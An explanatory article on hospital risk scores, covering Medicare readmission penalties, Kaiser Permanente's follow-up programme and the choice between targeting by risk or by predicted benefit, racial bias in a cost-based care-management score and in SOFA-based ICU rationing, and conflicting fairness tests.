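SPARRA and PRISM predict a patient's risk over the next year. Hospitals in the United States more often predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge, largely because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays less to hospitals whose patients return too often. Many hospitals therefore give the patients with the highest scores extra help after discharge. In Northern California, the health system Kaiser Permanente ran one of the best-studied programmes of this kind. The programme seems to have prevented readmissions, but its records suggest that it helped some patients at lower risk more than those at highest risk.

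### How Medicare penalises readmissions

In 2011, 3.3 million US patients returned to hospital within 30 days, at a cost of $41 billion (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020, *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*). Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals with high readmission rates since October 2012. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the six conditions and procedures the program covers in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. Any unplanned return within 30 days of a stay for one of these counts against the first hospital, whatever the cause and whichever acute hospital the patient goes to. For example, a heart failure patient who is readmitted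 with a broken hip three weeks after discharge counts.

For each condition, CMS calculates

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmission rate / expected readmission rate.

The top figure reflects the hospital's own results, and the bottom one estimates how an average hospital would have done with the same patients. The resulting cut applies to the hospital's payments for all Medicare patients, including those with other conditions. According to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, the maximum cut rose from 1% of base payments in 2013 to 3% from 2015, and CMS uses three years of data.

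Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that CMS is penalising 2,334 hospitals in fiscal year 2027, or 80%, up from 78% the year before. These are the first penalties to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. A hospital can lose money for being above the median of a group of similar hospitals on just one condition, so the high percentage doesn't mean that four in five hospitals give poor care. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, thought the direction of the incentive was right but that the penalty might be inequitable and in some cases too large.

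### The dispute over deaths

A hospital can reduce readmissions by looking after patients better, or by turning away patients who need to come back. Turning them away would increase deaths.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure and pneumonia rose by 0.22 percentage points after the government announced the programme in 2010, or about one extra death for every 450 patients discharged.

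Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, using data from 9.2 million hospital stays between 2006 and 2014. They checked whether monthly trends changed when the government announced the programme and again when the penalties began. After the announcement, heart failure readmissions, which had been flat, started to fall by 0.085 percentage points a month. Deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, and that trend did not change significantly at either date. Much of the rise was among patients who sought no further acute care, nearly half of whom had gone to hospice for end-of-life care.

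For heart failure, the two results conflict less than they appear to. Khera and colleagues estimate that deaths rose 0.006 points a month faster after the announcement, with an interval from 0.002 slower to 0.015 faster. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, that adds up to 0.18 points, with an upper limit of 0.45. Wadhera and colleagues found a rise of 0.22 points, which is well within that range. For pneumonia, the results do conflict, because the upper limit from the same calculation is only 0.06 points.

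Researchers writing in The BMJ also report that hospitals that reduced readmissions tended to reduce deaths. This is reassuring about hospitals in general, but well-run hospitals may do better on both, and the finding doesn't rule out harm to some patients. Medicare introduced its penalties for high readmission rates almost everywhere at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. The evidence makes a large rise in deaths unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

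The payments gave hospitals a stronger incentive to prevent readmissions than deaths. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues point out that in fiscal year 2016, a hospital could lose up to 3.0% of its payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths within 30 days.

### Scores that rank patients at discharge

The simplest readmission scores use a few facts from the patient's record. LACE adds points for the length of the stay, whether the admission was an emergency, other illnesses, and emergency department visits in the past six months. HOSPITAL uses seven items, including haemoglobin, sodium, admissions in the past year and whether the patient was on a cancer ward. Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, report that HOSPITAL reaches an AUROC just over 0.70 on data from several countries. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers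 a readmission model that runs automatically in its software, and its AUROC in tests has generally been near 0.7 too.

Hospitals usually set a cut-off on the score. The Mayo Clinic programme described in *Overcoming challenges in real‐world evidence generation* required at least 59 points on LACE+, an extended version of LACE, and two or more chronic conditions. Eligible patients received a home visit from a nurse and regular phone calls for up to six months.

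More complex models have improved on these results only moderately. NYUTron, a language model that researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York trained on the hospital's clinical notes, reached just under 0.80 in 2023. Notes contain details that a points table omits, such as a doctor's worry that nobody at home can help with the medicines.

Much of what causes a readmission happens after the model has made its prediction. A patient may misunderstand a prescription, fall or catch an infection. Fewer than 20% of readmissions are for the same acute diagnosis as the first stay (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk of Readmission*). Whether a returning patient is admitted also depends on the doctor on duty.

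A model that predicts every patient's risk correctly could still have a low AUROC. Suppose 800 patients each have a 10% risk of readmission and 200 each have a 30% risk. A model that gives each patient the correct risk has an AUROC of only 0.63, because 80 of the 140 patients who return come from the low-risk group. The AUROC could be higher only if patients' true risks differed more widely, or if the model had information that separated them further.

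### Kaiser Permanente's follow-up programme

Kaiser Permanente introduced its Transitions Program at 21 hospitals in Northern California between January 2016 and May 2017. At 6 a.m. on the day a patient was due to leave, software calculated the patient's risk of dying or having an unplanned readmission within 30 days. It automatically assigned patients with a risk of 25% or more to the programme. Those with a lower risk received whatever follow-up their doctor thought appropriate.

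A case manager visited the assigned patients at the bedside, called them within 48 hours of their return home to go through the discharge instructions, and arranged an early appointment with their primary care doctor. The case manager then called weekly until day 30. Patients with a score of 45% or more, or without social support, were called every other day in the first week and at least twice in the second. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* says the case managers, who were nurses and social workers, also looked for housing, family and money problems.

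Marafino, Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (2021), using 1.5 million hospital stays from 2010 to 2018. They applied the same score to patients discharged before the programme began, so they could compare changes over time in patients above and below the 25% cut-off. They also compared patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been nearly alike apart from the follow-up.

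| Effect of assignment to the programme | Readmission within 30 days | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All patients at 25% or more | 2.5 points lower (2.0 to 3.1) | No difference (odds ratio 1.00, 0.95 to 1.04) |
| Patients near the 25% cut-off | 2.7 points lower (2.2 to 3.2) | 0.7 points lower (0.0 to 1.4) |

The agreement on readmissions is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. The first assumes that readmission rates for high-risk and low-risk patients would otherwise have changed in the same way. The second does not need that assumption but applies only to patients near the cut-off. The result for deaths is weaker because its interval reaches zero and the first method found no effect.

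The size of the effect is a little surprising because case managers' initial outreach succeeded with only 35.7% of the patients. If nobody else benefited, the programme would have had to lower readmissions by about seven percentage points among those it reached. Later calls may have reached many of the others, or something else may have caused some of the fall.

### A high risk can be hard to change

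The Kaiser software chose patients by their risk,

P(Y = 1 | x),

where x is what the record contains and Y = 1 means readmission. But a follow-up programme exists to change that risk. Its benefit for a patient is

P(Y⁰ = 1 | x) − P(Y¹ = 1 | x),

the chance of readmission without the programme minus the chance with it. Steventon and Billings call a patient's capacity to benefit "impactibility" and argue that hospitals should consider it alongside risk.

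Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients and enough nurses to follow one of them.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions without follow-up | 500 (50%) | 250 (25%) |
| Readmissions with follow-up | 490 (49%) | 200 (20%) |
| Readmissions prevented | 10 | 50 |
| Patients followed per readmission prevented | 100 | 20 |

If nurses were assigned using a perfectly calibrated risk score, they would go to group A and prevent 10 readmissions. They would prevent 50 in group B, where 20% of readmissions are preventable, compared with 2% in group A. Improving the score's accuracy wouldn't help, because it already gives each group's exact risk. Net benefit wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since it counts every true positive equally, whether or not the readmission was preventable.

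These differences are medically plausible. A patient with advanced cancer may return because the cancer is getting worse, which a phone call can't prevent. Someone who has just started five new medicines may be less ill and need only an explanation of how to take them to avoid being readmitted.

### When risk is good enough

Ranking by risk works well if a programme prevents the same fraction of readmissions at every level of risk. If that fraction is r, then

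benefit = r × risk.

If the programme prevents a fraction r = 10% of each patient's risk, a patient at 50% gains 5 percentage points and a patient at 25% gains 2.5, so ranking by risk matches ranking by benefit. The ranking would still be right if the fraction differed between these two patients, as long as the fraction for the higher-risk patient was more than half the fraction for the other. Ranking by risk fails for group A because the fraction prevented there is only a tenth of that in group B.

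Marafino, Schuler and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right to choose patients by risk. The MELD score predicts death from liver failure within three months, and giving donor livers to the patients with the highest scores saves the most years of life. They also cite analyses of other treatments in which a small high-risk group received most of the benefit. A risk model is also more practical, because a hospital can build one from ordinary records before it has a programme, whereas estimating benefit requires data on people who did and didn't take part. A low risk also limits the possible benefit, because a programme can't lower a 3% risk by more than 3 percentage points.

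The Kaiser evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the fraction was constant. If it had been, the average effect above the cut-off should have been larger than the effect near it, because nearly all patients above the cut-off had higher risks. It was slightly smaller, 2.5 points against 2.7, even though the highest-risk patients received more phone calls. The intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak.

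### Where on the risk scale the benefit lay

Marafino, Schuler and colleagues reanalysed the same records to estimate the programme's benefit for each kind of patient. They used a causal forest, a method that builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree groups patients by how much the programme affected them, rather than by their risk as an ordinary prediction tree does, and compares treated and untreated patients within each group. The method uses separate patients to choose the groups and to estimate the effects, so that a chance difference that shaped the groups doesn't also bias the estimates.

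The estimated benefit was largest at a predicted risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero at higher risks. It also varied among patients with the same risk. For otherwise typical heart failure patients, the estimates ranged from a 6-point fall in readmissions to a 2.5-point rise. Patients whose blood tests showed more severe illness at discharge tended to benefit less.

A rise in readmissions needn't mean harm. The programme told patients which symptoms they should return to hospital for, so some of the extra readmissions may have been necessary. A model designed only to minimise readmissions would steer the programme away from these patients, even if an early return saved their lives. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues therefore suggest including deaths and other outcomes when deciding whom to follow.

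The researchers estimated how many readmissions each way of choosing patients would have prevented in 2018. The alternatives to the 25% rule select the patients with the largest estimated benefit within each band of risk.

| Who receives follow-up | Patients followed | Readmissions prevented (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 25% risk or more | 39,985 | 1,246 (1,110–1,381) |
| Top 10% by benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 (1,294–1,628) |
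| Top 20% by benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 (2,262–2,694) |
| Top 50% by benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 (3,925–4,990) |

By these estimates, choosing the same number of patients by expected benefit instead of predicted risk would have prevented twice as many readmissions. Part of the gain comes from including patients outside the high-risk group. Patients with a predicted risk below 25% accounted for 63% of all readmissions, so a programme limited to higher-risk patients could have prevented at most 37%.

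The weakness is that the software never assigned anyone with a predicted risk below 25% to the programme, and about four in five patients on the top-20% list would have come from that group. The forest had to estimate their benefit from people above the cut-off who resembled them in age, diagnosis or blood tests but had a higher overall risk. The pneumonia data had the same positivity problem. As a check, the researchers showed that the forest's total for the existing programme (1,246) was close to the earlier evaluation's (1,210), but that total covers only patients above the cut-off.

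Evidence from elsewhere is limited. *Virtual Transition of Care Clinics and Associated Readmission Rates* found fewer readmissions among moderate-risk patients who attended a video clinic after discharge, but patients who keep appointments may differ from those who don't.

### What randomised trials found

Donzé and colleagues used a simplified HOSPITAL score to select 1,386 high-risk patients at four Swiss hospitals and randomly assigned half to extra care from a discharge nurse. The nurse checked their medicines, spent 15 minutes teaching them about their illnesses, planned a visit to their doctor, and telephoned them around days 3 and 14 after discharge.

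Within 30 days, 21.0% of the patients who received the intervention had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19.3% under usual care. The difference was 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 5.9 points higher. The researchers had hoped to cut an expected rate of 27% by a quarter, or almost 7 points, and the trial rules out a benefit that large. Poor delivery can't explain the result, because nurses reviewed medicines for 98% of the patients and reached more than 90% by telephone. But 43% of the patients had active cancer, which adds points to the risk score, and many of their readmissions may have been unavoidable.

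More patients died with the extra care than without it (32 compared with 18). The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04) and was one of many secondary results, and it is hard to see how a medicine check and two phone calls could have caused it. Chance is the most likely explanation, but a hospital running a similar programme should still count deaths as well as readmissions.

Kaiser Permanente then tested its programme on lower-risk patients. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (2025) describes a new model that estimated benefit by predicting each patient's risk twice, once with the programme and once without. Between May and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 9,959 patients at 19 hospitals to the programme or to usual care. All had a risk below 25% and a high predicted benefit.

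Readmissions were 7.7% with the programme and 8.2% without, a result compatible with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 0.6. The earlier estimates for the top-20% list implied a fall of about 6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial used a different model, left patients with frequent admissions out of the analysis, and included many people who declined the programme or whose referrals case managers cancelled. But excluding the patients least likely to take part made little difference. The forecast of doubling the number of prevented readmissions was probably far too optimistic.

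The researchers also point to a fall in readmissions over time. Before the trial, the number of readmissions was 97% of what the risk score predicted, and during the trial it was 79%. Most of this fall must have had another cause than the programme. Only half the patients were assigned to it, and their readmission rate was 6% lower in relative terms than that of the other half, so the programme would have reduced total readmissions by about 3%.

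Earlier records from the same hospitals show how misleading a comparison without randomisation can be. Before the trial, case managers had chosen some low-risk patients for the programme themselves. Even after adjustment, these patients had 15% more readmissions or deaths than the others, presumably because the case managers had picked people they were worried about for reasons the data didn't capture.

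Like the randomised trials that Snooks and colleagues reviewed, these two tested the follow-up care but not how patients were chosen for it. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a newer model, built from 41,935 discharges in Taiwan, and caution that ranking patients by risk doesn't identify who will benefit from a particular intervention.

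Marafino, Schuler and colleagues had proposed a trial with three arms: follow-up for patients above the existing cut-off, for those with the largest predicted benefit, and for everyone with a predicted risk between 10% and 25%. The trial would have to be very large, because detecting a 10% relative fall in a readmission rate of 8.2% takes about 17,000 patients in each arm. The difference between two ways of choosing patients could be even smaller, since both would select many of the same people.

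## Racial bias in a care-management score and in ICU rationing rules

Kaiser Permanente chose patients for follow-up by their risk of readmission or death. Many other US health systems choose patients for extra care using commercial scores, which often predict how much each patient will cost. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Two years later, researchers found a related problem in the score that many US states planned to use to ration intensive care.

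### A cost score used as a measure of need

The hospital in the 2019 study ran a care-management programme that offered patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It automatically put forward for enrolment patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it prompted their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

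Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the care-management score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

The model's label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it predicted that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, then

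E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

The score was calibrated for cost and biased for need. A more accurate prediction of cost would have had the same bias.

All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport or time off work, and that mistrust or doctors' attitudes may reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Black patients' spending fits these explanations, with lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

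Comparing selection rates by race would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so the score might have seemed to favour them.

### What the 46.5% figure means

The study's best-known result is that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups' patients at the margin were equally ill. They did not move sicker White patients up from below the threshold. The simulation also used the number of conditions patients actually had that year, which no model could know in advance. The result therefore shows how large the gap was, but Black patients would probably make up less than 46.5% of those selected by a fairer model.

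A second experiment gives a better idea of what such a model would do. The researchers used the same kind of data, again without race, to train three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
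| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays, the costs of which are called avoidable. Total cost therefore wasn't the best label even for a health system that wanted to save money. The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the total-cost model, and the patients it selected accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

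Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to a combination of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

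Even a better measure of need doesn't identify who will benefit from care management. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most, and the Kaiser results give some reason to doubt this assumption.

### Rationing intensive care by predicted survival

Black patients missed out on help from the care-management programme because their scores were too low for their needs, whereas under the pandemic plans a patient could lose a ventilator by scoring too high.

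US states wrote ICU rationing plans, called crisis standards of care, for emergencies in which hospitals cannot provide intensive care to everyone who needs it. Staff would give priority to the patients most likely to survive instead of treating patients in order of arrival. Most plans estimated survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), the sum of six scores from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst) for the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and consciousness. A widely copied system from Pennsylvania gave first priority to patients with fewer than 6 points and last priority to those with 12 or more.

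Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, tested SOFA on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. About a quarter were Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, it wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. The 81.6% figure in the study's abstract is the share of Black patients in the lower groups who should have been in the highest one, according to one of the researchers in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*.

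More detailed scores had the same fault. LAPS2, which Ashana and colleagues also tested, had a higher AUROC than SOFA (0.76 against 0.68) but erred in the same direction for both races. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA and two other intensive care scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among African American and Hispanic patients.

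Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 111,885 ICU stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, 14.9% of them by Black patients. In the Pennsylvania system's top-priority group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. They then raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalise death rates among the Black and White patients who would get a bed. They counted every Black patient who moved up in priority as wrongly deprioritised.

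| Rules | Severe shortage | Intermediate shortage | Low shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (top priority below 6) | 2,601 (15.6%) | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) |
| New York (top priority below 8) | 1,501 (9.0%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |
| Maryland (top priority below 9) | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |

The percentages are shares of all Black patients' stays. Even the smallest number, 379, is more than half of the 669 stays that the Pennsylvania rules would have excluded in a low shortage.

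But these counts are probably too high, because a two-point change makes the group averages equal by adding Black patients at much higher risk. The 2,601 stays in the first row were by Black patients with 6 or 7 points, and 9.4% of them ended in death (calculated by subtracting one of the study's priority groups from another). The rate for White patients with 6 or 7 points was 11.1%, so SOFA did overestimate the danger to these Black patients, but their risk was still far above the 3.8% average for White patients in the top group. If the aim is to give equal priority to people with equal chances of survival, the comparison should be between patients near the cut-off. On these figures, a Black patient with 6 or 7 points had about the same risk as a White patient with half a point less. Half a point may be too little, since the figures don't adjust for differences between hospitals and Miller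 and colleagues found a wider gap after adjustment, but two points looks like too much.

### Why SOFA overestimated the risk

Part of the explanation is age, which SOFA ignores. The Black patients in Miller and colleagues' study were nearly eight years younger on average. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* tested a version of the score that included age. In the data used to build that version, 20.5% of Black patients died, while SOFA alone predicted 23.6% and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%. Among White patients, 25.9% died, while SOFA alone predicted 22.9% and SOFA with age predicted 24.6%. Adding age removed more than half of the error for White patients but less than a third of it for Black patients.

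The kidney points also contribute to SOFA's racial error. SOFA measures kidney function by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. People with chronic kidney disease can have high creatinine for years, so a high reading doesn't necessarily mean that the kidneys have just failed. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20.4% of Black patients' stays involved a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients' stays. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same kidney points. Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA without creatinine had a smaller racial error. But other components can have the opposite error, since Black patients died more often than White patients with the same points for blood clotting.

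Both 2021 studies used patients from before the pandemic, and the evidence from COVID-19 patients is less clear. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients at five Yale hospitals were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found no clear difference in deaths between Black and White patients at another health system after adjusting for SOFA, age and other factors (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.54). If SOFA had greatly overestimated Black patients' risk there, they should have died less often than White patients with the same score.

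SOFA was also a poor choice for COVID-19 patients of any race. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that age alone predicted deaths among 2,648 of these patients better than SOFA did.

### When hospitals scored real patients

In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their ICU patients under the Massachusetts plan in case they ran out of ventilators. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the scores of 498 patients. The plan put 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The hospitals found enough beds and ventilators, so nobody lost treatment because of a score.

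With so few patients, the difference was only just statistically significant, and it doesn't show that the scores were wrong. In hospital, 26.6% of the Black patients and 20.8% of the White patients died, but this gap could be due to chance. Black patients were more than twice as likely as White patients to have COVID-19.

Riviello and colleagues argue that if racism has made some people sicker, a rule that favours patients with better chances of survival will direct scarce care away from those people. This would be true even with a perfectly accurate score, because the objection is about whether saving the most lives should be the only aim.

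### What changed in the plans

Massachusetts revised its plan before the two large studies appeared. The first version, dated 7 April 2020, combined SOFA with points for chronic illness. Advocates objected that this would count against disabled people and minority groups, and within two weeks the state replaced the illness points with doctors' estimates of whether the patient would survive one year or five years. The October revision, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), dropped the five-year estimate and modified SOFA to reduce the effect of chronic kidney disease.

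The Massachusetts Medical Society's *Comments Relative to Crisis Standards of Care Draft Planning Guidance* supported a cap on points for kidney disease, because the disease and the raised creatinine that comes with it disproportionately affect people of color. The Center for Public Representation's *CPR and Coalition Partners Secure Important Changes in Massachusetts' Crisis Standards* reports that the final plan required two physicians to agree before a one-year prognosis could lower a patient's priority, and that it allowed patients to appeal.

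Other states changed their rules less. The Network for Public Health Law's *Addressing Disparities in Crisis Standard of Care Implementation* (2021) reports that federal civil rights officials worked with several states to remove criteria based on long-term survival. But in September 2021, months after both studies, Idaho activated rules that ranked patients by SOFA, according to BMJ's *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and revised ventilator triage guidance* (2021).

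In October 2025, researchers published SOFA-2, an updated score they had tested on more than 3 million ICU admissions but not separately by race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. The score ranked patients about equally well in every recorded racial group, and calibration differed only modestly between groups. Errors were larger by age, as the score predicted too many deaths for patients under 45 and too few for those over 75. Among the 14.3% of patients whose race was unknown, the odds of dying were almost twice what the score implied, perhaps because the sickest patients arrive unable to answer questions. An audit that excluded patients of unknown race would therefore miss many of the deaths.

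### Why two tests of fairness can conflict

The studies of the cost score and SOFA mostly tested whether the same score meant the same thing for Black and White patients. An audit can instead compare error rates, by checking whether the score catches the same share of patients who have the event in each group and falsely flags the same share of those who don't.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known dispute over these two tests. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, racially discriminatory because its error rates were unequal. The developer replied that the score was calibrated. Mathematicians have since proved that a score can't pass both tests except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the event is equally common in both groups.

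For example, suppose a ward score gives each patient a risk of either 50% or 10%, both figures are correct in both groups, and an alert goes off at 50%.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk | 500 (250 deteriorate) | 200 (100 deteriorate) |
| Patients at 10% risk | 500 (50 deteriorate) | 800 (80 deteriorate) |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 56% |
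| False alerts among patients who stay well | 36% | 12% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses 17% of the deteriorating patients in group A and 44% of those in group B. It misses a larger share in group B because more of that group's patients have low scores. To catch 83% in group B, as in group A, nurses would have to respond to 500 of its patients at 10% risk while not responding to group A patients at the same risk. The PPV in group B would fall to 21%, and 67% of its patients who stay well would have a false alert.

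The conflict follows from the definitions. If π is the share of a group that has the event, then

false-positive rate = sensitivity × π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence (π), their false-positive rates must differ unless there are no false alerts or no true alerts.

For rationing, calibration seems the better test, because the plans were meant to give equal priority to patients with equal chances of survival. Obermeyer and colleagues also chose a form of calibration, because the programme was for people with complex needs. On a ward, a large difference in sensitivity is still worth investigating, because the score may lack information about one group's illnesses.

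The cost score was poorly calibrated for need, and SOFA was poorly calibrated for death. Changing the cost score's label and SOFA's kidney points reduced these errors, so the mathematical conflict doesn't excuse them.

### Subgroup results for a ward score

*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested Epic's Deterioration Index, a ward score built into its electronic records, at eight Midwestern hospitals. The index ran in the background for five months in 2021, and staff couldn't see the scores, so their responses didn't affect the results. Its overall accuracy in predicting mechanical ventilation, ICU transfer or death was modest.

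The researchers used a single alert threshold and divided each group's results by those of a reference group. For Black patients, sensitivity was 1.21 times and PPV 0.97 times that for White patients. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, sensitivity was 0.64 times that for White patients, but only 33 of their hospital stays included a deterioration. If the index caught 30% of deteriorations among White patients (an invented figure), a ratio of 0.64 would mean catching 6 of the 33 instead of 10. A difference of four stays is too small to establish a racial difference, though the result justifies a larger study.

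The difference by age was similar in size and was based on more patients. Sensitivity for patients under 60 was 0.56 times that for older patients, while PPV was 1.56 times as high. At this threshold, the index missed a larger share of the younger patients who deteriorated, but its alerts for younger patients were more often correct. A lower threshold for younger patients would probably bring both figures closer to those for older patients. Byrd and colleagues also added the ratios into one overall measure, which can hide such problems because the average of 0.56 and 1.56 is slightly better than equal.

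The label may also distort the comparison. Byrd and colleagues suggest that their hospitals might move White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients. An accurate model would then appear to underestimate risk for White patients and overestimate it for American Indian patients. (The paper reverses these directions, apparently by mistake.) Such a delay would not explain the low sensitivity for American Indian patients, because if staff moved only the sickest of them, most of those counted as deteriorating would have had high scores, and sensitivity would look better. A delay in moving Black patients could likewise produce the good result for them, which makes that result less reassuring.

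### Oxygen readings and darker skin

Some bias is already present in the measurements before any model runs. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Most early warning scores use this reading. NEWS gives 3 points for an oxygen saturation of 91% and 1 point for 94%. If a patient's true saturation is 91% but the device shows 94%, the patient could get a total score of 3 instead of 5, which is the threshold for an urgent review.

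Under rationing rules, the same error would work in the patient's favour, because a lower SOFA score means higher priority. The error could therefore hide part of the bias from creatinine. Miller and colleagues' data suggest that this effect was small. Black and White patients with the same points for lung function had similar death rates, and the overall racial difference remained when the researchers used only oxygen measurements from arterial blood. Intensive care units take arterial samples often, but ordinary wards rely much more on the oximeter. SOFA-2 also uses the oximeter for some patients without a blood measurement.

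An audit by race could easily miss the problem on a ward, because doctors deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care use the same oxygen reading as the score. A patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may get neither an alert nor a transfer, and the audit will then count the low score as correct. Checking scores against deaths or arterial blood samples would be more informative.

### Should a correction use race?

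The cost score and SOFA were both biased even though neither used race. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that removing race from the inputs leaves in other data shaped by past discrimination. The Network for Public Health Law makes a similar case against colour-blind rationing plans. Ignoring race can also work against the plans' own aim. If Black patients survive more often than White patients with the same score, a rule that ignores this difference will sometimes give the last bed to the person less likely to live.

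One argument against using race is that nobody knows exactly what it stands for in these data. Miller and colleagues call it a social category and couldn't identify the cause of the difference they found. A correction for race would help Black patients with healthy kidneys as much as those with chronic kidney disease, and wouldn't help White patients with the disease. The right correction may also vary between places and illnesses, as the COVID-19 results suggest, and a large one could give Black patients priority over others with better chances of survival. Staff would have to decide what to do when a patient's race is unknown. Civil rights law is a further obstacle, and the Massachusetts plan told staff not to consider race.

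Correcting the cause of the error avoids many of these difficulties. The new label for the cost score removed 84% of the measured bias without using race, and a limit on kidney points helps anyone with chronic kidney disease. Such changes should come first, though they may leave some bias. A hospital needs to record race to check whether the changes have worked, even if it never uses race in a score.

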